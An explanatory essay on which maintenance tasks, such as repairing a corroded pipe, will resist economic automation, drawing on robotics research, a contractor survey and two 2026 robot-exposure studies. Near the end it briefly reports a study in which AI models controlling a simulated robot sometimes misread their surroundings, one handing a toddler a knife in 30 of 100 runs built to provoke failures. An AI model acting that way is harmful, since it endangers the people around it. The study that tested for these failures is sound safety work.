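# Which physical maintenance tasks will resist economic automation longest, and why

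## What it means to automate a maintenance task

Maintenance is the work of keeping existing things in working order. It includes clearing drains, fixing leaking pipes, patching roads, cutting branches back from power lines and replacing worn machine parts. For machine tools, which cut and shape metal in factories, maintenance accounts for up to 35% of lifetime cost, according to *Maintenance automation* (Friedrich, Gulde and colleagues, 2025). Factory robots have welded car bodies for decades and computers have taken over a lot of office work, but people still do most maintenance on site with handheld tools.

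Questions about how long that will last, and for which tasks it will last longest, are easy to word so loosely that nobody could later score the forecasts.

### A question that events can settle

A maintenance task is economically automated in a country when machines do most of the work there, measured by time, with no person on site, because that costs less than paying a person. A useful forecast specifies the task, the country and the date. Asking whether robots will do repairs is too vague, because some robots already do a little and no robot does everything.

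"Most of the working time" means more than half of the hours a competent person would have needed. Counting the robots' own hours would give slower robots more credit for the same work. Suppose that clearing every blocked kitchen drain in Germany would take people a million hours a year. The task is economically automated in the year when machines, working alone and more cheaply than people, clear blockages that would have taken people more than 500,000 hours. A robot that clears one drain in a demonstration flat adds perhaps one hour towards that threshold.

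"No person on site" means that nobody is there to do the work, watch over it or stand ready to rescue the machine. A tenant who only opens the door doesn't count as a person on site, but one who has to hold the torch does. An intervention is any moment when a person must help, correct or rescue a robot. Google DeepMind (2026) tests whether the model that directs its robots can predict if a task is possible and request human help when uncertain. The site stays empty if somebody can give that help from an office, but not if they have to drive there.

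The cost condition excludes a lot of working technology. From the late 1980s, small companies developed mobile robots for factory transport, floor cleaning and security patrol, and found many eager customers. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec (2000) called these robots "technically successful" but recounted that most customers lost interest once they learned that each installation and route change needed slow, expensive work by scarce specialists. The condition also excludes robots that work where people can't, such as in pipes too narrow for a worker, because they don't undercut anyone's wage. Friedrich and colleagues found that most existing maintenance robots were of this kind.

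The question should also specify a country, for the same reason. A machine that is cheaper than an electrician in Zurich may be far more expensive than an electrician in Hanoi.

### Four outcomes that look alike

When a headline announces that machines have taken over some piece of maintenance, any of four things may have happened.

In the plainest sense, a maintenance task is automated when a robot has replaced the worker. For example, a robotic mower can cut a fenced lawn every night with nobody there. It counts towards the economic automation of mowing where it costs less than a gardener's hours.

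A task is mechanised when a machine makes the worker faster. A plumber with a powered drain auger, a motor-driven cable that bores through a blockage, finishes a job much faster than one with hand rods. Each drain may then take fewer plumber-hours, and some plumbers may lose work, but a plumber still has to be there to do the job.

In teleoperation, a person does the work from a distance through a robot. Pilots on ships, and some in offices ashore, steer underwater vehicles that turn valves on seabed oil wells. Nobody is at the wellhead, but the job still needs a human operator throughout. Teleoperation is hard to tell from autonomy on video. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* contrasts Google's footage, which the company describes as fully autonomous, with a high-profile demonstration of Elon Musk's Optimus robots in which human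 operators held the controls. A useful measure is the number of minutes of human control per hour of robot work. At sixty, a person is controlling the robot the whole time. At three, with one operator covering a dozen machines, the machines work on their own most of the time and the task can pass the test.

Redesign is different again, because it removes the task. A sealed bearing that holds a lifetime's supply of grease eliminates routine greasing without the need for a robot. The effect on the worker who did the greasing is much the same as replacement, but redesign has separate causes, so a forecaster could not predict it from progress in robotics.

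### Why the unit is the task, and why repair stands apart

A job is a bundle. A plumber drives to the house, listens to the customer, finds the leak, cuts out a length of pipe, fits another, tests it and writes the bill. Machines can take over one of these and leave the rest, and the job then carries on with different contents. "When will robots replace plumbers?" therefore asks for an average over pieces of work that may have very different dates. (Exposure scores, which rate how far a job's tasks match what a technology can do, rest on a similar breakdown, but a match is not a replacement.)

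Even "fix the leak" is too broad to treat as one task, because it includes inspection to establish whether something is wrong, diagnosis to identify the fault, and repair to correct it. Progress in automating these steps has been very uneven. In a manuscript dated January 2022, Friedrich and colleagues wrote that fault diagnosis and condition monitoring (sensors that track a machine's health) were well known, but that human operators still made most of the corrections. The robots they surveyed for process plants and conveyor systems mainly did inspections. When robots did service and repair work, people had programmed both the task and the path by hand.

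That survey is almost five years old and its details have surely changed, but the reasons behind the pattern look more durable. An inspection robot has to reach an object and bring back pictures, and if a picture is bad, it can usually take another. Diagnosis can run on a computer in another city. Repair means pushing, cutting and twisting the object itself, so a mistake can leave it worse than before. Friedrich and colleagues also made this distinction in their own work, stating that their robot takes assemblies apart and puts them together but does no repair tasks. A forecast for "sewer maintenance" that doesn't separate these tasks will probably be right about camera inspection and wrong about repairing broken pipes.

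### How a robot senses, plans and moves

A camera gives a robot's computer a grid of numbers, each representing the brightness or colour of one point. Moravec (1984) wrote in *Robots That Rove* that a good picture contains about a million such numbers, and that picking out doors, screwdrivers and teacups from them is a formidable problem. Other sensors measure distance or the force at the robot's wrist.

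Planning turns a goal into steps. Friedrich and colleagues work through the example of removing a screw. Their program uses a computer drawing of the assembly, camera data, or both to calculate which way each part can come free. A part resting on a flat plate can leave in any direction in the half-sphere above the plate. If the part also touches a wall, the wall blocks half of those directions. The program keeps only the directions that every contact permits, then builds a plan from four actions: move, twist, put and pull.

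The plan for removing the screw is a single twist with a screwdriver, but carrying it out takes several steps. The robot fetches the screwdriver, moves roughly into position, uses its camera to close the remaining gap, removes the screw, carries it to a set place, lets go and returns the tool. It approaches in two stages because the first estimate of the screw's position is never exact. If an action fails, the program can work out another plan.

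This chain relies on a great deal of prior knowledge, and small errors carry over from one step to the next. In an example from Moravec's 1984 essay, a robot is told to go to the third door in a corridor and fetch a cup. Posters and poor light hide the second door from its door-recognition program, so the robot miscounts and turns in at the fourth door, which leads to a stairwell, even though nearly every part of the program has worked correctly. Moravec also saw that industry preferred arms bolted to the floor because conditions on an assembly line are nearly identical each time, so a cheap method tuned to them beats an expensive general one. Maintenance mostly happens in unstructured environments, meaning places that nobody has arranged for robots and that differ from one visit to the next.

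*Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad ways of getting a robot to act. Engineers can write a mathematical model of the system and program a controller for one task, which works well in predictable places but requires reprogramming for anything new. Or they can have the robot learn from data, which copes better with disorder but usually requires large datasets and a lot of computing.

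To build a robot foundation model, engineers train one large model on broad data (web images and text, recordings from many robots, videos of people) and then adapt it to particular tasks. Parada (2025), writing for Google DeepMind, describes one that turns visual information and instructions into motor commands. Engineers hope such a model can do a learned task with objects or in places that were not in its training data, or recombine learned skills to do a new task.

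Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) gives a fair picture of how far that goes. The company, which builds such models, asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which it had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, the robot completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it aloud, step by step, and after several coached runs the company could train a higher-level model to give the instructions instead. The company searched its training data for air fryers and found two episodes of a robot closing one, along with some material from a public dataset.

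Coaching is the interesting part for maintenance. The factory robots of the 1990s failed commercially because every new route needed a specialist, and a robot that an ordinary person can talk through a new job would reduce that cost. But the technology is still at an early stage. Psiris and colleagues list slow and costly computation, scarce robot data and unforeseen failures among the open problems, and Engadget reported that Google had trained its model specifically for every task in its 2026 video.

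### Moravec's paradox and tacit knowledge

One of two common explanations for why manual work has resisted automation is Moravec's paradox, the idea that skills people find easy can be hard for machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that getting them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old was very hard or impossible. He attributed this to evolution. Seeing and moving rest on hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, and they don't impress us because everyone can do them. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he wrote that chess-like reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and that people are not very good at it.

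Erdil (2024) makes this argument more precise in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. The human genome holds far too little information to specify the brain's connections, so evolution must have tuned the way the brain learns. It would have tuned most heavily the skills that are both old and important for survival, which are mostly perception and movement. Erdil therefore expects software engineering and the abstract parts of research to be automated before the work of plumbers and car mechanics. He gives no dates and calls the picture speculative.

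The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the claim. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find neither group interesting. If they leave both out, the remaining tasks will show the paradox whether or not it holds for tasks in general.

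That is a good objection to a general law, but it does less to weaken the narrower observation that robot hands have lagged behind computer reasoning, which is all that a maintenance forecast needs. Nearly every repair needs eyes and hands, so the paradox puts nearly every repair in the same late group. It is useful for distinguishing plumbing from programming, but very little help in predicting whether drain or roof repairs will be automated first.

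The other idea comes from the economist David Autor's *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), which builds on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. This unstated knowledge is called tacit knowledge. A mechanic can feel that a bolt is about to shear and ease off, but can't state the rule he is following, so a programmer can't code it. Autor described how engineers can get around this obstacle by simplifying the surroundings until the machine needs less judgement, or by letting the machine learn from examples.

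Tacit knowledge explains why hand-written programs did so badly at repair, but it is an obstacle to that one method. The obstacle shrinks once another method works, and Autor's argument gives no basis for predicting when that will happen. The change can be abrupt, as it was in computer vision. Vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, but hadn't yet used graphics chips to run them.

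Moravec's paradox gives no dates, so Moravec estimated one from computing power. He compared the human retina with computer vision programs, scaled the result up to a whole brain, and set it against the growth of computing power. In his 2000 essay, he suggested that "universal robots", programmable for almost any simple chore, might exist by 2010 on computers running 5,000 million instructions per second. Personal computers had passed that speed by then, but the robots had not appeared. Benjie Holson, who designed a set of household challenges for robots, erred in the opposite direction. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras alone and simple grippers, after they managed almost all of the challenges within three months.

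Knowing when machines will be able to do a repair is not enough to predict when automating it will be economic. Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than fifteen years ago, as Narayanan notes, and electric power took some forty years to replace steam in factories. How soon a capable machine becomes the cheaper way to do most repairs of a given kind depends on how often it fails, what each visit costs and how much paid work it gets. Moravec's and Autor's arguments concern what is hard for machines to do at all, and neither includes figures for these factors.

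## One household repair, step by step, and what makes it hard for a robot

Following one job step by step helps explain why some repairs are harder for a robot than others. This example is invented, but plumbers would recognise it. In a 1930s house, a galvanised steel water pipe (steel coated with zinc to resist rust) has corroded through behind a wall, and the owner has noticed a damp patch in the hallway.

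### From the call to the clean-up

The work starts on the phone, where the plumber asks whether the damp patch grows when nobody is using water. If it does, the leak is probably in a supply pipe, which is always under pressure. If it grows only after showers, a waste pipe or a cracked seal around the bath is more likely. At the house, the plumber carries the tools past a pram and up a narrow stair, shifts a washing machine and spreads a dust sheet. They also ask about earlier building work, because old boards and paint may contain asbestos or lead. If they get this wrong, contaminated dust spreads through the house without anyone noticing at the time.

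Next the plumber has to find the leak, which is often some way from the damp patch because water runs along a pipe or a timber before it soaks in. They close every tap and watch the water meter. If the dial still turns, water is escaping under pressure. If it stops when they close the valve that feeds the water heater, the leak is on the hot side. Then they check the wall with a moisture meter and feel for cold or soft plaster with the back of a hand. That might narrow the search to half a metre, but the plumber still has to decide where to cut and may open the wall at a dry section of pipe.

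Before cutting, the plumber shuts off the water. If nobody has touched the main valve for twenty years, the handle may be stiff, and the plumber has to judge whether the cause is limescale, which will give way, or a spindle that is about to snap. Once the valve is closed, they open the lowest tap to drain the pipes. If the tap keeps trickling, the valve hasn't closed fully, and the plumber has to go out and close the one in the street.

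The plumber opens the wall with shallow cuts, since a cable or a gas pipe may run behind the plaster. The sound and drag of the saw change as the blade breaks through, and the plumber stops within a few millimetres. Cutting a cable usually trips the breaker at once, but a nick in its insulation may cause no trouble for years.

The worst part is loosening the threaded joint next to the leak, which has rusted tight. The plumber uses two wrenches, one to turn the fitting and one to hold the pipe still. Without the second, the twist would travel along the pipe to the next joint, perhaps two metres away behind undamaged plaster, and could start a leak there. As the plumber pulls harder, a creak and a small sudden movement mean the thread has broken loose, while a slow, springy give means the pipe itself is twisting. The two feel different but look much the same on camera. If the joint won't turn,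 the plumber may soak it in penetrating oil and wait, heat it with a torch a hand's breadth from dry timber, or give up and saw through the pipe.

Even deciding which way to turn takes some thought. In WHYY's *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I.*, Nikhil Krishnaswamy, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, explains that a language model can learn that right tightens and left loosens, but which way is "right" depends on where the worker is relative to the pipe. Someone reaching around from behind has to turn the opposite way.

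After removing the joint, the plumber cuts the pipe back to sound metal. If the cut end shows that rust has thinned the pipe wall, they cut further and may have to open more of the plaster. The new part has to match an old diameter. Copper shouldn't be screwed directly onto the steel, because contact between the two metals speeds up the rusting. If the right fitting isn't in the van, the job stops for a trip to the merchant. The plumber again relies on feel to tighten the new joint, which will drip if it is too loose and can crack if it is too tight.

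To test the repair, the plumber opens the valve slowly, because a rush of water can shake old joints and knock loose rust that then blocks the taps. They dry the new joint, wrap it in tissue and watch the meter for 15 minutes. A bad joint sprays within seconds and a smaller leak wets the tissue, but the slowest leaks go unnoticed until they leave a new stain in the spring.

The plumber must also decide when and how to close the hole, because damp timber behind fresh plaster grows mould. They may leave it open for a week to dry, or fit a removable panel. Then they hand the owner the rusted piece of pipe and explain that the rest is the same age. Whether the owner should replace all of it now or wait depends on their savings, whether they plan to sell, and how much they trust the plumber. If the plumber explains this badly, the owner may not pay the bill, or may call angrily after the next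 leak.

Several of these errors show up late or in another room. This is a problem for any robot that learns from recordings, because a video of the job would end with a dry joint and a satisfied customer whether or not the work was good.

### A checklist of six features

The difficulties in this job recur across maintenance work, and six features cover most of them. Each feature gets a score of 0, 1 or 2. The table describes what 0 and 2 mean, and 1 falls in between. For contrast, the last column gives scores for mowing a large open lawn.

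| Feature | Scores 0 if | Scores 2 if | Pipe | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety between sites | sites are nearly alike | layout, materials and age differ each time | 2 | 0 |
| Difficulty of access | a machine can drive up to the work | it must climb, squeeze or cut its way in | 2 | 0 |
| Need for touch and force | contact is light or steady | success depends on feeling how a part gives | 2 | 0 |
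| Hidden condition | everything that matters is in view | the worker learns the real state only midway | 2 | 0 |
| Harm from a mistake | someone can redo the work cheaply | a mistake can easily kill or maim | 1 | 1 |
| Little repeated work at one site | the same job recurs every week or so | the job comes up once in many years | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **11** | **1** |

The pipe repair gets only 1 for harm because a botched joint usually ruins a ceiling without hurting anyone. Work on a gas boiler would get a 2. Mowing the lawn also gets a 1, since blades can injure a child or a hedgehog, although robotic mowers use small blades under a guard. On every other measure, the two jobs are near opposite extremes for maintenance tasks. Grass is much the same from one lawn to the next, the mower is kept beside the lawn, and the same lawn needs cutting again within days.

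Variety, access, touch and hidden condition limit what a robot can do. The potential for harm determines how reliable it must be, and the amount of repeated work determines how many jobs can share the cost of having it there.

The totals are rough because the six scores overlap and there is no good reason to weight them equally. For example, the plumber needs so much touch partly because so much is hidden. A task that totals 11 isn't eleven times as hard as one that totals 1, and a single score of 2 may be enough to prevent automation. The scores are more useful for comparing tasks and seeing what would change them. With an access panel over the pipe and modern fittings behind it, the same leak might score 6 or 7. But houses last a long time, so most repairs will be in buildings that weren't designed for robots to repair.

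A space that is hard for a person to access may be easy for a machine. A metal air duct is miserable for a person to work in, but it suits a small vehicle quite well because it is smooth, straight and empty.

### What machines already do in buildings

Duct cleaning is one of the older uses of robots in existing buildings. A technician at the opening drives a small tracked vehicle with a brush and a camera through the duct. Similar vehicles crawl under ground floors and spray insulating foam on the underside of the boards, with an operator nearby. Window-cleaning machines hang from the roof of a tower or cling to the glass by suction. These are real maintenance or improvement jobs, but the machines work over surfaces without taking anything apart, and much of the work is mechanised or teleoperated.

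Machines for new buildings have attracted more attention. Construction Owners describes two that large American contractors have adopted. Canvas's machine spreads and sands the filler on new plasterboard walls, and Dusty Robotics' small wheeled printer draws the positions of walls and services on a bare floor. In pilot projects, the printer worked five times as fast as a two-person crew with chalk lines, according to Built In's *Is the Construction Industry Ready to Embrace Robots?* The printer needs an empty floor, and it takes the positions from a digital model of the building, which a 1930s house doesn't have.

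Bricklaying machines also build new structures. Fortune (2019) reported that Hadrian X, from the Australian company FBR, could build the walls of a complete home in a day, using bricks twelve times the usual size. Recent investment has gone to similar work. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reported a $200 million funding round for Gravis Robotics, which automates excavators. Gecko Robotics, listed in Building Design+Construction's *50 companies delivering robotics in construction* (2026), does work on existing structures, but its robots are best known for inspecting boilers, tanks and pipes.

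The most quoted figures on how many firms use construction robots come from BuiltWorlds, a research and events company for the construction industry. BuiltWorlds (2026) announced that 79% of the general and specialty contractors it surveyed used robots on their sites "to some degree", up from 29% in 2025. The trade magazine Contractor (2026) repeated both numbers.

They don't fit the company's other figures. Its survey from the year before put robot use in 2025 at 46%, down from 65% in 2024, according to Building Design+Construction's *Contractors increasingly view construction robotics favorably* (2025). The key points of BuiltWorlds' *2026 Annual Equipment & Robotics Benchmarking Report* (2026) include a rise of nearly 45%, which would take 46% to about 67%. The groups that BuiltWorlds lists for 2026 also add up to 67%: 32% had piloted a robot, 19% used robots selectively and 16% used them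 regularly across projects. So two thirds looks like the better figure, though almost half of those firms had only run a trial.

The sample may also have been tiny. BuiltWorlds doesn't give the number of respondents in its announcement, but 31 is the smallest number that fits all the percentages in its summary on jobsite robots, *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026). If 31 firms answered, chance alone could shift a share of two thirds by about 17 percentage points either way, so the drop from 65% to 46% and the return to 67% might mean very little.

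How the firms used robots is more informative than how many used them. Layout was the most common use, at 45%, followed by scanning or documenting finished work, at 35%. No other use exceeded 6%, which would be two of the 31 firms. These gaps are wide enough to hold up even with considerable sampling error. No respondent had made robots a standard part of operations. BuiltWorlds concludes that robots have arrived first in mapping and measurement, "not in physical trade tasks".

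The evidence shows that most building robots are used for new construction or on large plain surfaces. But a survey of contractors mostly reaches firms that put up buildings. A plumber with a small repair business would be unlikely to respond, so the survey can't establish that repair robots are absent.

Other evidence on repair is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) lists general repair among the jobs where current robots can do little of the work, even in highly controlled settings. In *Technology and the Trade*, retired master plumber Al Schwartz writes that plumbing and heating will need craftsmen until somebody invents a machine that can install a whole system and make it work. Repair is harder than installation in an open frame, where the parts are new and nothing has rusted.

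Roof repair usually begins with a ladder. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* lists climbing ladders and scaffolding among the abilities that would make humanoids more valuable on building sites, along with walking on uneven ground and handling small tools as deftly as people do. As for electrical work, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg told The Week, in *The robot revolution*, that no robot could change a light bulb. A laboratory could disprove that at any time, and one may have already, but replacing a bulb is much easier than tracing a fault through eighty-year-old wiring.

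### Whether the trades are safe

The television host Mike Rowe summed up the popular view in Axios' *Blue-collar revenge* (2025) when he said that AI is coming for the coders but "not coming for the plumbers". Krishnaswamy gave reasons for this view to WHYY in about 2023. Engineers built each model for a specific task. The acrobatic robots in promotional videos moved through places that their makers had mapped beforehand, whereas a plumber may go from a cramped terraced house with rusty pipe to a new flat on the same day. A robot plumber would need training data from many such places, and even then an odd viewing angle could make it fail. Someone would have to buy the cameras, pay plumbers to label the footage and pay for the computing, and he suggests it might be easier just to pay a plumber.

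Part of this is now out of date. Physical Intelligence's air-fryer trial showed some transfer, though it was clumsy. Data are also less of a barrier than they were, if only because a company with enough money can offer free repairs in return for recordings. The arguments about cost and unfamiliar situations have held up better, and a corroded joint behind a wall is close to the worst case for both.

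Roger Wakefield, a master plumber interviewed for the same programme, entered the trade after a friend told him in 1981 that robots would never do plumbing. That prediction has held for 45 years, but Wakefield himself won't say never. He says only that he hasn't yet seen a robot that can do the work.

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees that physical jobs will take longer to automate than desk jobs, but calls their safety "only a temporary thing" (quoted in Royle, 2025, *The scientist that helped create AI says it's only 'a matter of time'*). He bases this on a loop in which companies deploy robots, use the data the robots collect to build better ones, and then deploy more.

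The loop is plausible, but it depends on what the deployed robots do. Machines that print lines on concrete floors collect data about those floors, not about seized fittings, and no firm will send a robot to free seized fittings until it can do so tolerably well. Unless skills learned in warehouses and kitchens transfer to old pipework, someone will have to pay for data from old pipework before the work brings in any income. Bengio's argument applies to repair almost as well as to packing boxes if those skills transfer well, but if they don't, repair could lag far behind while robots spread everywhere else.

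In *This time, we are the horses*, Tony Seba, Adam Dorr and Bradd Libby of the think tank RethinkX expect machines to displace workers quickly, as cars displaced horses. Between 1907 and 1922, the horse's share of private vehicle-miles on American roads fell from 95% to under 20%. This shows how fast a change can happen once the machine is cheaper, but it is a much weaker guide to plumbing. A car only had to move people along a road, which it did at a fraction of the horse's cost per mile. Fixing the leak in the hallway takes a dozen different tasks, and the owner still needs a plumber if the robot can do only ten of them.

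The safe case is stronger for this job, at least until someone shows a robot doing all of it in houses it hasn't seen before. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) suggests that humanoids may go to homes first, which could weaken that case. A household robot that does the laundry would already be there when the damp patch appeared, so nobody would have to pay for its journey. It also wouldn't matter that the pipe leaks only once in thirty years, because other chores would cover the cost of the machine. The job's score for repeated work would fall from 2 to perhaps 0. The robot would still need the right fitting and a wrist sensitive enough to detect whether the thread or the pipe was starting to turn.

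## What studies of robot exposure say about repair work

A six-feature checklist is practical for a single repair, but a country has thousands of kinds of task. To compare them, economists compile exposure scores for hundreds of occupations into an index. Two indices of robot exposure published in autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other about repair. General repair scores low in one, while installation and repair work ranks near the top of the other.

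Both studies use O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates the abilities it requires, such as manual dexterity or night vision. One study scored the tasks and the other the abilities.

### Scoring tasks by what robots can do today

Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff wrote the task study for the AI company Anthropic. They took about 19,000 tasks from some 900 US occupations and had a language model rate whether today's robots could do each physical task. Then they weighted the results by working time and employment. Only autonomous machines that sense and act counted as robots, so a digger with a driver did not.

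Physical tasks take up 46% of American working time, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study. Robots can do about three-quarters of that work, or 34% of all working hours. The ratings also covered where a robot could do each task, which was mostly in places that suit robots.

| Where today's robots can do the task | Share of all working time | Share of physical work |
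|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | about 12% | 26% |
| Only in a setting built for robots, such as an assembly line | about 23% | 50% |
| In an orderly human workplace, such as a warehouse | about 10% | 22% |
| In an unstructured environment, such as a road | about 1% | 2% |

Household repairs happen in places that nobody has arranged for a robot, such as a 1930s hallway, so they require what the bottom row describes. Driving jobs are among the most exposed in the study, and cars probably account for a good part of that 1%.

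General repair scores low even in highly controlled settings, so tidying up the site wouldn't be enough to let robots do it. A controlled setting removes most of the variety between sites and most of the difficulty of access, two of the six features that made the leaking pipe so hard. If robots still can't do the work there, the remaining features must be the obstacle, and for most repairs those are touch and hidden condition.

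The ratings can be imprecise because some O\*NET tasks are very broad. One entry for general repairers covers replacing defective parts with hand and power tools, which could mean a cracked battery cover or a seized pump. A single rating hides how differently robots might perform on the two jobs, a difference that matters for a maintenance forecast. Demonstrations should also make robots look better than they are, because companies film successful attempts and seldom publish how many failed. Repair scores low despite this bias, so the low score is probably right, at least for 2026.

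### What the cost figures imply

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff found that robots are cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks. That is less than a hundredth of the 34% of working time that robots can handle in at least some settings.

To compare the cost of a robot with that of a worker, an economist has to add up the robot's purchase, set-up and upkeep and spread the total over the useful work it does. The result depends heavily on how much of a job the robot can do, as two cases that 최 reports from the study show. In packing, robots can do 97% of the work, and they compete with people on cost. A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the joint, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing the welder. A plumber's work is far more like the welder's than the packer's.

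The study's best-known forecast is that robots will need 40 years to become competitive for 10% of job tasks if their prices keep falling at the past rate, about 3% a year. After 40 years of 3% falls, a robot would cost 0.97⁴⁰ of today's price, or about 30%. The study estimates, by comparing costs task by task, that robots would be competitive for 10% of job tasks if they were 70% cheaper. The 40-year figure also depends on a guess that prices will keep falling at the past rate, and it is very sensitive to that rate. The table shows how long the 70% fall would take at other rates, along with the 80% fall needed for the welding robots to match the welder's cost.

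| Yearly fall in robot prices | Years until robots compete for 10% of tasks | Years until they match the welder |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 | 53 |
| 5% | 24 | 31 |
| 10% | 12 | 15 |
| 20% | 5 | 7 |

There are reasons to expect robot prices to fall faster than 3% a year. Many manufactured goods get cheaper by a roughly fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. If that percentage is 20% for robots, a 3% yearly fall means that the total doubles about every seven years. If it doubled every two years, as it might while a new kind of robot goes into mass production, prices would fall by about 11% a year and the 40 years would shrink to 11. If prices fell by only 3% a year but wages rose by 1%, robots would reach the same cost relative to wages in 30 years.

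However, a robot may cost less than deploying it. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026), the second of the two exposure studies, cites earlier research in which the cost and time of deploying robots were major barriers relative to the hardware. Making a robot arm cheaper does not reduce the engineer's fee for installing it.

Even the current cost of a robot is disputed. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, gives two widely different figures in its title. If prices fell 3% a year, they would take more than 90 years to drop from $35 to $2. With so much disagreement about the current cost, a date based on a slow decline in price can't be worth much.

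The near-term result is sturdier. A price cut of 20% would raise the competitive share only from 0.3% to 0.8%, by the study's estimate, and at the past rate that cut takes about seven years. Something other than the ordinary drift of prices would have to change for robots to undercut people widely before the mid-2030s. And for much of repair the price trend is beside the point, since a cheaper robot is no help with a joint that no robot can loosen. (What a single visit would cost is a separate calculation, which depends on travel and on how busy the machine is.)

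### How fast the remaining work is shrinking

Another trend in the study matters more for repair. By Legate-Yang and Massenkoff's estimate, about 2% of the physical work still out of robots' reach has come within it every year.

If each year robots continue to become able to do 2% of the work that is still beyond them, the fraction of that work remaining after *t* years would be 0.98ᵗ. It would fall to one half after about 34 years, around 2060, and to one tenth after 114 years. The work that no robot can do would shrink from 12% of working time today to 6% in 2060.

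The rate is less certain than this suggests. Extending it back 50 years implies that robots could do nearly 30% of physical work in 1976, when most of them were fixed arms that welded, sprayed paint or unloaded other machines. That looks high, even counting work in settings built for robots. If the true figure was 10%, the average rate since then has been nearer 2.5%, and the halfway point comes after 28 years.

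Easy tasks are automated first, so the average difficulty of what remains keeps rising. A constant rate also ignores this, because it treats every remaining task as equally likely to be automated next. Suppose half of the remaining work is automated at 4% a year and the other half is never automated. The overall rate starts at the measured 2%, but after 34 years 62% of the work is left, compared with half at a constant 2%. Since general repair scores low even in controlled settings, much of it probably belongs in the half that resists automation.

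But repair tasks also share obstacles, so automation could come abruptly. Freeing a seized valve and loosening a rusted joint both need a hand that can feel a part begin to give. A robot with this skill could probably take on hundreds of kinds of repair within a few years, after decades of almost no progress in automating them.

There are signs that ability is growing faster than 2% a year would suggest. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra, a general-purpose model not built specifically for robots, beat leading specialised robot models at handling objects and tools. The paper's own experiments, which gave Claude models everyday situations first as text and then as the controllers of a simulated robot, were less encouraging. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but in the simulation they often failed to understand their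 surroundings, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 runs out of 100. The team designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so 30% isn't a normal error rate, but it suggests that a model's performance in text overstates what it can do when controlling a robot. The research group Epoch AI also judged that robots weren't yet reliable enough at the harder tasks it reviewed for widespread commercial use.

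For repair, 34 years is a reasonable middle value with a very wide spread around it. A forecaster who expects the shared obstacles to be overcome soon should estimate a much shorter time, while one who thinks each kind of repair will need its own data and tools should estimate a longer one.

### Scoring abilities by how far they relate to robotics

Sartor and colleagues studied exposure by starting with what robots can do. They had a language model extract categories of robot from 78 academic, industry and standards documents, then merged the results into 16 capabilities, such as grasping, walking over terrain, planning a path and sensing force. O\*NET describes every occupation by the same 52 human abilities, so pairing each capability with each ability gives 832 combinations.

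For each pair, a second language model rated how far using the robot capability would directly engage the human ability, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). The researchers asked it 20 times per pair, five times in each of four roles, including a robotics engineer and an occupational therapist. They then averaged the answers and divided by four, giving a score from 0 to 1. Finger dexterity scores 1 when paired with dexterous manipulation and 0 when paired with flying.

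An ability's relatedness to robotics as a whole, *Rₐ*, is the sum of its 16 scores. Spatial orientation, or knowing where you are and where things are around you, scores highest, at 11.75. Manual dexterity scores 7.00 and written expression 0.31.

An occupation's exposure is the average relatedness of its abilities, with more weight on those that matter more in the job. In symbols, for an occupation *o*:

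*Eₒ* = Σ *Rₐ* *wₒₐ* ÷ Σ *wₒₐ*

The sums run over the 52 abilities. The weight *wₒₐ* is the importance of ability *a* in the job times the level of *a* that the job requires, with each rating divided by the maximum of its scale (5 for importance, 7 for level).

In an invented job with just two abilities, manual dexterity has importance 4 and level 4, for a weight of 0.46, and written expression has importance 2 and level 2, for a weight of 0.11. The job's exposure is 5.7. If the two abilities swap ratings, so that the job is mostly writing, exposure drops to 1.6. The last step restates every result as a distance from the average occupation in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

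Installation and repair occupations have an average robot exposure score of 0.92, fifth among 22 job families, compared with 1.12 for construction and 0.69 for building and grounds maintenance. A score of 0.92 means that repair jobs are 0.92 standard deviations above the average job, not that robots can do 92% of repair work. If the scores followed a bell curve, a job at that level would rank above about 82% of occupations. Tree trimmers, airline pilots, and the operators of machines that lay and maintain railway track are among the 20 most exposed of all 774 occupations.

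Sartor and colleagues told the language model to "assume the robot possesses the stated capability" and to ignore cost, reliability and regulation. They call the result an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work, and say it should be used as a ranking rather than an absolute level. Their checks partly support the ranking. A different language model produced almost the same order of occupations, with a correlation of 0.98, but the check against human judgement was small, with seven people rating 50 of the 832 pairs.

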